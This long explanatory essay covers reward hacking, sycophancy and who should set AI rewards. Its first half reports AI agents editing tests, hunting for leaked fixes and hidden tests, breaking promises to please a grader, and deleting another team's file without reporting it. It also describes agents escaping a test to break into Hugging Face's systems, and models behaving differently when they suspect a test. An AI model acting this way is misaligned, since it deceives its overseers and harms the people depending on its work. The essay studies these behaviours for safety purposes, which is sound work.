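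OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a bias with the reward it was supposed to check. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and it launched the model because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

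The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels when the user reads it. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's encouragement may regret it six months later, but nobody goes back to change the rating. A reward model fitted to such ratings learns their bias towards answers that feel good at the time, and strong optimisation can make that bias worse.

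Sycophancy remained a problem in the industry after OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o. In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Questions in both areas seldom have a correct answer that would show a pleasing one to be wrong.

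### Passing the tests with a wrong program

Developers can use automatic tests instead of human ratings to reward computer code, but the reward then depends only on whether the code passes those tests. Suppose a developer wants a program that splits a restaurant bill in whole pence. The shares must add up to the bill, and no two may differ by more than a penny. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The developer writes two tests, splitting £9.00 among three people and £10.00 among four, and later tries two ways of improving them.

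| Program | Two original tests | With a third test: £10.00 among three must give £3.34, £3.33, £3.33 | Many random bills, checked against the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the first people pay any odd pennies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, and the last people pay any odd pennies | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rounds every share down, so pennies go missing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contains nothing but the answers to the tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |

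Under the original tests, all four programs receive the same reward, so training does not favor a correct one. The third test detects the missing penny, but it also fails a correct program, because the instructions didn't specify who should pay the extra, and it still rewards the program that only stores the answers. Testing with random bills separates the good programs from the bad ones, but only because two short rules cover everything the developer wants, which is not true of most software.

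Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, studied agents that could cheat on programming problems by storing answers in this way or by editing the test files. Adding tests that the agents could not see barely improved detection, but a language model used as a judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds such behaviour common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes cheat despite explicit instructions not to, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

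### How developers produce and check coding tasks

Training a coding agent takes many tasks with tests attached, usually taken from public software projects. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how these tasks are made. A developer finds a bug report and the change that later fixed the bug, then resets a copy of the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets the old version and the bug report. The reward comes from hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass once the bug is fixed. No person has to judge the result, so developers can produce such tasks in bulk.

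The weakness is that the answer already exists. If the developer resets the project carelessly, the later fix can remain in the files that the agent receives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents built from real past bugs. NIST evaluators also examined 40 cybersecurity tasks and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done the same. Such a leak inflates the score in an evaluation, and in training it rewards the agent for looking for an existing solution.

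Developers also select tasks by difficulty. Gui measured how much the reward varied between repeated attempts at the same task, because a model learns little from a task it always solves or always fails. Selecting tasks this way is sensible, but it could let the worst ones through. Suppose a task is impossible to solve honestly because a hidden test demands something that the bug report never mentions, but the model can find a copy of the original fix. In ten attempts, the model fails nine times honestly and passes once by using the copy. A hard but fair task could have the same 10 per cent pass rate, so the developer keeps the faulty task.

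A common training method then compares each attempt with the average of its group. The average here is 0.1. The attempt that copied the fix is 0.9 above it and the honest ones are 0.1 below, so training makes copying more likely and honest work less likely. Faulty tasks reinforce cheating most when honest attempts rarely pass. On an easy task where all ten attempts pass, including one that copied, every attempt equals the average, so training makes none of them more or less likely.

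Better task design removes many of these opportunities. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that affects the score. Simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The models were no less successful at the tasks after these changes. In 72 per cent of the reward-hacking cases, the models gave an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving.

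Developers can also inspect the record of each run before they reward it, but this gets harder as the runs get longer, and any cheating they miss is rewarded in training. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (Yang Liang, 2026) describes HackBench, a benchmark Meta used to test how well language models can do this inspection. It contains 169 records of AI agents doing research. In 41 of them the agent cheated on its own, and Meta's researchers inserted cheating into the other 128. A typical record has more than a million characters and about 260 commands, usually only one of which involves cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 at identifying the commands that involved cheating, which is about what a detector would score if it found 65 per cent of them and was right about 65 per cent of the commands it flagged.

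Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

### A habit that outlasts the faulty task

If a model learns to look for leaked answers, it may keep looking when there is nothing to find. Gui tested this with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from three large software projects. Gui had removed every trace of the later fixes, cut off the network and let the models read files but not change them.

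Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway. The agents usually began by working honestly and searched for the answer when they got stuck. They looked first in the project's history, and some then searched its raw storage and, after that, the rest of the machine. They rarely did this on easy problems.

Gui argues that the models acquired this shortcut from training tasks that leaked their answers. This is consistent with the fact that different models searched in similar ways, mainly on hard problems, where we would expect the habit to form based on the arithmetic above. But Gui had no access to the models' training, and a capable model might work out that a fix for an old bug probably exists somewhere. It is sensible for a programmer to check whether a newer version has already solved the problem. Gui allows for this by counting routine browsing of a project's history as honest,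 as well as remembering a fix seen in training. Searching a whole computer for the hidden tests is much harder to defend.

Cheating can also spread among agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

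The example also influenced agents when they worked on other problems. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents went on to cheat. These agents picked up the behaviour from what they had just read, so unlike a trained habit, it need not last beyond the conversation. But one weak check can still affect many agents that never encountered it.

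### Doing what the grader wants

Besides specific shortcuts, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader (whatever process scores its output) rewards and then providing it. This is hard to detect because a model that tries to help the user behaves the same as one that tries to score well, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research and from OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's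 documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = R₁ − R₂

where R₁ is how often a style appears when the model believes that the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often the same style appears when the model believes that the grader prefers the alternative. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users has a negative gap.

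The documents had to describe the grader's preference as conflicting with another party's. This was because when documents in early experiments described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a change of style could have been an attempt to please any of them.

The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, the results changed comparatively little during training.

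Preferences about code style are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with preferences about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing by any means and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
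|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually broke its promise when OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and usually kept it when they wanted the task done. In both cases it did what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

The study also connects this tendency to faulty tasks. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks whose tests the models could alter, and both had learned to do so. After this training, the average grader gap on one question of code style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the training seems to have taught the models to adapt their behaviour to the grader in general, as well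 as to alter tests.

The evidence of growth during training is limited because it comes from a single run of one model, without the safety training that would normally follow, and the tasks were mostly short. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the model had not absorbed them. This matters less when comparing versions of one model, since all of them were given the same documents.

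Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for the experiment. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of cases but aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a blunt example in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Other reasoning is so convoluted that researchers at OpenAI struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test.

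### The rates in December 2026

The latest measurements look much better than this history suggests. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave in its tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, with results for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or by crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

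The rates below for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's page. The other rates come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
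| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent. The differences between the leading models could therefore depend on one or two scenarios, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is too large for that.

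### Better rewards or better test-taking

The low rates may mean that developers have fixed their rewards, or that models have learned to recognise when someone is checking for cheating.

Several facts favour repair. Developers had plenty of faults to fix, and Thaman's results suggest that simple fixes help a lot. Google DeepMind's rate was 62.8 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.0 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon, although the two models may differ in much more than their rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which METR, a testing organisation, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol had one of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table. The tests were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but the change is hard to explain if nothing had improved. OpenAI has also tried rewarding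 good conduct directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built realistic situations for training traits such as truthfulness and fairness, hoping these would carry over to other settings.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model can still notice that a situation looks like a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also saw it when they presented GPT-5.5 directly with a conflict between grader and user. The model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer.

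But recognising a test does not always make a model behave well. Some models in Gui's study identified the task as a benchmark and kept searching for the answer. A model that pursues a high score has more reason to cheat if it predicts that only the hidden tests count than if it predicts that someone is checking for cheating. A low rate of cheating in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in the other.

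Task difficulty also affects reward hacking. In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the developers' later training suppresses reward hacking only when the model can find an honest solution.

The developers do not treat good results as proof that a model will behave well. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests that include a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The note followed an incident in July 2026 in which, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents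 escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Researchers could test these explanations directly by giving the same tasks to copies of a model that hold different beliefs about whether anyone is checking for cheating. The copies should cheat equally rarely if better rewards explain the low rates, but the copy that believes it is unobserved should cheat more if test-taking explains them. Højmark and colleagues have shown that researchers can change such beliefs in o3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, but their experiments did not include the models at the top of Gray Swan's table. For those models, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that they seldom cheat on ordinary tasks they can solve.

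## Who has a claim to specify the reward

Even a model that never cheats is trained toward an aim that somebody chose. Engineers can settle part of that choice by measurement, for example by checking whether a test suite catches incorrect programs. The rest depends on whose interests count and how much, which engineers cannot settle by measurement.

### One trip across town

A self-driving taxi's passenger would put speed, price and a smooth ride in the reward. Pedestrians want the car to give way and keep its distance, and other drivers don't want it to hold them up. The maker has to consider damage claims, wear and whether customers come back. The city cares about congestion and pollution, and may want to keep through traffic out of side streets. Knox and colleagues also count taxi companies and regulators among those with a stake. They add that how much weight each party's interests receive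 will differ between manufacturers, and perhaps between regions with different driving cultures.

Suppose the taxi can make a trip in three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Way of driving | Passenger's time | People on foot who have to wait | Total delay to other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side streets, at the speed limit | 10 minutes | 6 | None |
| Side streets, slowly, giving way | 13 minutes | 1 | 2 minutes |
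| Main road | 15 minutes | None | 4 minutes |

Suppose the reward is minus the passenger's travel time in minutes, minus w for each person who has to wait. The weight w is then the longest delay to the passenger, in minutes, that is worth accepting to spare one person a wait. If w is below 0.6 (36 seconds), the fast drive through the side streets gets the highest reward. If w is between 0.6 and 2, the slow drive through the side streets does, and if w is above 2, the main road does.

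This reward ignores other drivers. With w = 3, the taxi takes the main road, which scores −15 against −16 for the slow drive through the side streets. If the designer also subtracts 1 for each minute of delay to other drivers, the main road scores −19 and the side streets −18, so the taxi goes back to the side streets. The people who live there might prefer no taxis at all, but none of the columns includes that preference.

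More data would make the figures in the table more accurate, but it would not determine w. A passenger with a train to catch wants a low value and a parent on the side street wants a high one, and neither is mistaken about traffic. No single value suits both, because the taxi can drive only one way at a time. Knox and colleagues suggest that ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the local context as an input. That would help when two cities differ, but not when two people in the same place want different values.

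### What each claim rests on

The designer can claim expertise. Writing a reward is hard even when everyone agrees on the aim, as the trained participants in Booth and colleagues' study found, and people without training would probably do worse. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, want algorithm designers in safety-critical fields to become more like civil engineers, whom public authorities certify and trust with important infrastructure. But an engineer's ability to calculate what load a bridge will bear does not entitle her to decide which neighbourhood gets a bridge. Similarly, a reward designer can work out what the taxi will do when w is 0.5, but has no special knowledge of what a stranger's wait is worth.

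The company that deploys the system has a claim to specify its reward because it owns the system and may have to pay for the damage it does. There is a good argument for giving power to whoever is liable for mistakes. A firm that pays for crashes has a reason to prevent them, while a committee that pays no damages can demand the impossible or approve something dangerous. However, liability covers only harms that somebody can trace and prove, such as a crash. Six people who are each held up for ten seconds will never sue, even if this happens thousands of times a day. The company also owns only its taxis, not the streets they use. Gilbert and colleagues ask under what conditions a company's algorithm could take control of public roads to run its fleet without anyone's explicit permission.

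Users have a claim because they consent to use the system and usually understand their own purposes better than anyone else does. If someone who hires a taxi or opens a chatbot knows what the system does and can easily leave, overriding her wishes looks paternalistic. But she can consent only for herself, not for others the system affects, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. Her consent also means less if the system influences what she will want next. Gilbert and colleagues warn that a system can anticipate and shape people's behaviour before they have expressed it. For example, a viewer who keeps watching videos has in some sense agreed to each one, but not to a policy that learned which videos would keep her watching.

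People who neither own nor use the system have a claim simply because it affects them. In *Assumptions of Making Things Computable*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2021) holds that those who will suffer the consequences should take part in determining goals and reward functions. This is most convincing for people who bear a risk, gain nothing from it and cannot avoid it, such as a child who walks to school along the side street.

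It is hard to decide who belongs to the group. The taxi affects pedestrians if it uses the side streets and other drivers if it uses the main road, so the list of people entitled to decide depends on the decision itself. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. It would also be odd to give everyone on the list an equal say when one person risks an injury and another loses ten seconds. And well-organised residents might use their say to push traffic onto a street whose residents are less organised.

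An elected city council avoids the boundary problem, because its voters are a fixed group that includes people who never take taxis. It can also settle disputes in a way the losers accept: most drivers more or less keep to speed limits they would have voted against. These are the best arguments for public authority. But a majority can outvote the few people who bear the risk, and a city's powers stop at its borders, while people in many countries use the same language model. Governments can also abuse this authority. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, note that some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims.

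Companies can also spend money to influence who governs. *‘Give the American people a say in how AI develops’* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost. A political fund with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $7.6 million against him. A group that had received $20 million from Anthropic spent money to support him.

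Some of the conflict between these claimants disappears if each decides a different question. The passenger can choose the destination, the designer can choose how to detect that someone is waiting, and the city can set the speed limit. But someone still has to set w, and none of these claimants has an obvious claim to do so.

### Fair terms for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task of aligning AI is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to discover the one true morality. He considers three ways to find these principles. We could look for values that people already share, perhaps for different reasons, as many do with human rights. We could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society.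 Or we could combine people's actual views through voting or a similar method.

Shared values would rule out a taxi that regularly injures people, but they probably permit all three ways of driving in the table.

The veil of ignorance goes further, because someone who might turn out to be either the passenger or the pedestrian cannot favour her own side. It does not determine a value for w, however, because she still has to decide how cautious to be. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person behind the veil would choose whatever gives the highest average welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls argued that she would protect whoever ends up worst off. If only time matters and each wait lasts ten seconds, the fast drive takes 11 minutes of people's time in total, the slow one about 15 and the main road 19, so under Harsanyi's rule she would choose the fast drive. Under Rawls's rule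 she would first consider the person with the most to lose. If that is a child whom the car might hit, she would choose one of the other two options.

Voting would produce one, but it would depend on who voted and how the votes were combined.

In 2025, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea in *A Matter of Principle?*, which presents alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", and propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. They argue that both targets give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that neither justifies the system's behaviour to the people it affects. On this view, a taxi that did exactly what its passenger intended could still be misaligned, because it would ignore everyone else's claims.

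That seems right about the taxi. But people who disagree about w may disagree just as much about the process, for instance about whether the panel should have more seats for people who walk to the school than for people who drive past it. A company could also imagine what a fair process would have decided instead of running one.

### When a private reward sets public policy

One driver's short cut through a side street is a private choice, but a reward function shared by a fleet of a thousand taxis determines how much traffic the street gets, much as a council road sign would. Gilbert and colleagues write more generally that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy".

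Gilbert and colleagues take their main real-world example from social media. YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it, with more than 70 per cent of views coming from recommendations. Gilbert and colleagues connect those recommendations with disturbing videos for children and with political upheaval in Brazil. The company chose viewing time as its target, but the target also affected people who had no part in choosing it.

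The example has two weaknesses. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that these sites largely relied on other kinds of machine learning, and they use the term "human-driven RL" for the way engineers retrained and redeployed those systems in pursuit of a target. They also leave open whether political instability comes from the target a platform optimises or just from the presence of conspiracy videos on it. The argument about who should decide does not depend on the answer, because a company that chooses a target for millions of people is making a decision about them even if the target turns out to be harmless.

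Gilbert and colleagues also argue that outsiders need to be involved early. People can judge whether other machine learning systems are fair by looking at their outputs, but in reinforcement learning the main risk lies in the original specification, so somebody has to examine that before the system goes into use. Designers specify what the system observes as well as its reward, and a taxi with no record of who had to wait cannot take waiting into account, whatever the value of w. Gilbert and colleagues would leave the design work with engineers, but they think engineers need help setting goals. They want courts, agencies and civil society groups to take part, using published records of the design choices, which they call Reward Reports.

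The word "often" matters in their claim, because a robot that carries mugs around its owner's kitchen sets no public policy, whatever its reward. The comparison with policy is most convincing when a single reward governs many people who can't easily avoid it. Self-driving taxis on public roads meet both conditions. A chatbot with many users meets the first, but whether it meets the second depends on how easily they can switch to another and how much its answers affect people who never use it.

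### What the number leaves out

Hildebrandt doubts that a reward can capture what matters. She argues that things that matter are not computable, but that people can make them computable in different ways, with different results. In the taxi's reward, the number of people who have to wait is a proxy for something like the safety and ease of a street. Another designer might count near misses, or children who walk to school alone, and the taxi would then behave differently.

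She also warns that people can come to define a thing by the proxy that was meant to stand for it. A street would then count as good for walking as long as nobody had to wait on it, even if nobody dared to walk there.

Hildebrandt's worry is more basic than the one Bowling and colleagues address. They take preferences as given and prove which ones a reward can express. Hildebrandt questions whether people's concern for a street exists as preferences before somebody turns it into numbers.

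Hildebrandt concludes that choosing a proxy is a political decision, which calls for deliberation and the participation of the people who are "made computable". She does not recommend refusing to measure. Refusing would not solve the problem, because anything missing from the reward gets a weight of zero, like the vase in the robot's path.

She writes that the rule of law decides the space within which a reward function can operate, not the goal. If the city bans through traffic from the side streets, only the main road is left, and nobody has to agree on a value for w. A ban is crude because it applies even when the streets are empty, but residents can read it, vote on it and challenge it in court, which they couldn't do with a number inside a company's training program.

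Law can also assign responsibility to the wrong party. In late 2021, a draft of the European Union's AI Act left out general-purpose AI. Hildebrandt objected that firms building products on a large company's model would then be responsible for that company's design decisions. The version the EU adopted in 2024 does place duties on providers of general-purpose models.

### A floor that preferences cannot lower

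Kazeev and Phan think giving people what they prefer is the wrong aim. They want developers to set fixed minimum standards for competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt a model to different people's values only where it would still meet those standards.

Their case rests on the gap between what people say they want from AI and what they reward in the moment. Users say they value honesty, but they give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Raters who lack expertise judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length. A model that adapted to local preferences in a place where bribery is routine would learn to help with bribes. They have in mind failures like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, where the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the sycophancy were real preferences.

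In their scheme, competence is the objective and the other three parts of the floor are constraints on how the model may pursue it. If no answer satisfies all the constraints, the model refuses. They explain why honesty should be a constraint rather than another term in the reward. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it, so a system that maximised health would learn to exaggerate. If honesty were a weighted term, a large enough health benefit would outweigh the penalty for lying, just as enough metres of progress outweighed a crash in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined.

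The floor is not fully fixed, and someone has to decide where it lies. Kazeev and Phan accept that a model with absolute standards would lose its users, so they would let it write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They also distinguish between laws that require a model to leave something out, such as the European "right to be forgotten", and laws that require it to state a falsehood. A model can comply with the first kind as narrowly as possible and disclose that it is doing so, but under the second kind the developer must obey or leave the market.

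They reject letting all the parties negotiate the standards, because people with bad values might use the procedure to approve those values. Any process like the one Gabriel and Keeling propose runs that risk, although a process that had to be justified to the people who lose out through bribery would be unlikely to approve bribes.

Someone also has to write the floor, and Kazeev and Phan list democratic legitimacy and the charge that the floor reflects a particular culture among the objections to their proposal. Requiring lawfulness gives public authority a role again, because somebody has to make the laws, even though Kazeev and Phan care mainly about whether a state applies its rules predictably and to everyone. The floor settles very little for the taxi, because all three ways of driving could be lawful and honest, and Kazeev and Phan treat a choice between contested goals as a legitimate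 matter for disagreement. Their proposal is more useful for a chatbot, where the answer people like may not be the true one.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

In practice, the companies that train the leading language models write the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both public, set out whom their models should obey.

The December 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's root rules, which nobody else can change, rank highest. Other OpenAI rules, which can vary between products, come next, followed by instructions from businesses that build on the model and then those from users. Defaults rank lowest, and the model can drop them when the context suggests that someone wants something different. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. For example, if a business restricts its assistant to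 questions about cooking, a user cannot lift the restriction. Text from anyone else, such as an email the model reads during a task, has no authority unless one of these parties grants it.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, but the ranking is not strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them. Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Anthropic keeps the final say on safety. Its stated reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and it does not claim special wisdom.

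Claude's constitution and the Model Spec protect outsiders but give them no say. Under the constitution, when Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The Model Spec has rules against helping to cause serious harm to others and against exposing people's private information. If outsiders had authority over a model while it works, anyone could take it over by sending an email, which is a good reason to give them none. If the taxi followed the same scheme, the taxi firm and the passenger could give it instructions, and the person at the kerb would depend on rules the maker had written.

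The ranking determines whose instructions a finished model follows, but not who writes the rules that training rewards it for following. Operators and users have no more formal authority over those rules than bystanders do. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public deliberate, could advise the companies, but the companies would be free to ignore the advice.

### What Americans want

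In September 2026, 1,502 registered US voters were polled for Who Decides, a nonprofit that Bores had just launched. According to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, voters in both parties wanted ordinary Americans, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to determine how AI develops. Half of the voters said that AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters cared about.

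Bores wants to "give the American people a say", so his group had an interest in the result. A contrast between the public and billionaires is also little evidence of what people think of the other possible decision-makers, such as regulators, courts and independent experts.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,202 adults in late September, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same survey, 86 per cent favoured requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In a survey from early 2026 that Gioino cites, 65 per cent of respondents, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government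 had done too little to regulate AI.

People can want AI regulated without trusting any particular regulator. In the survey reported in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), fewer than one in five people trusted big technology companies to manage AI, but nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, which included Congress, the Trump administration and state and local officials. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) found a similar pattern in December 2025, when eight in ten voters favoured careful development but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

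Small changes in wording can also change these figures substantially. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the exact questions from five polls. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, continue at the current pace or move faster. These options drew 30, 47, 14 and 5 per cent respectively, so 77 per cent wanted to stop or slow down. About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov offered similar options without mentioning safety, and only 55 per cent chose to stop or slow down. The two polls used different samples, but the mention of safety probably accounts for much of the difference.

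People may care more about independent checks on the companies than about taking part themselves. *AI Governance*, by fathomai, describes a survey in which 43 per cent called community input in AI decisions "very important", one of the lowest shares for any of the principles. None of these polls included a question as specific as how long a taxi passenger should wait for a stranger to cross the road.

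## Turning the wishes of several parties into reward terms and weights

A general poll about AI cannot set the weight w for the self-driving taxi, so the designer has to ask the people concerned more specific questions. The work has six steps: listing the parties, agreeing on what the system can measure, turning each aim into a reward term, learning how the parties trade off the terms, showing them the resulting behaviour, and revising. Most of the methods below focus on the trade-offs, but an aim that is dropped before that step will not receive a weight.

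### A food charity and the people it depends on

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers spent a year helping the people involved to design it.

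The researchers listed four parties: staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Between three and eight people from each took part, 23 in all. The people who eat the food did not take part, so employees of the food pantries and shelters spoke for them. The researchers reasoned that these people rarely know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them.

In earlier interviews, the parties had said what they thought a fair choice should depend on. Lee and colleagues kept the eight factors that came up most often and had reliable data, including the volunteer's travel time, the poverty rate in the area, and the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation. The parties had also mentioned how quickly an organisation could hand out food, but this factor was not included, so it had no influence on the result.

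To learn the trade-offs, the researchers showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and asked which should get the donation. Software fitted a weighted sum of the factors to that person's choices. Participants could then write their own rules, giving points to each factor, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 questions afterward. Finally, they saw both models, unlabeled, and picked the one that represented their views better. Of the 15 who reached this step, ten picked the model fitted to their choices and five picked their own rules.

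Writing rules and comparing pairs sometimes gave different answers for the same person. One staff member wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She kept the model based on her choices. A man from a recipient organisation chose his rules over a fitted model, although the rules matched 76 per cent of his answers in a final test and the model matched 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A designer who uses only one of these methods therefore gets weights that partly reflect how the question was asked.

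For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the charity counts the rankings as votes rather than combining the models into a single set of weights. Nearly all the participants thought some parties should have more votes than others. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. With only three staff members in the study, each had about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation.

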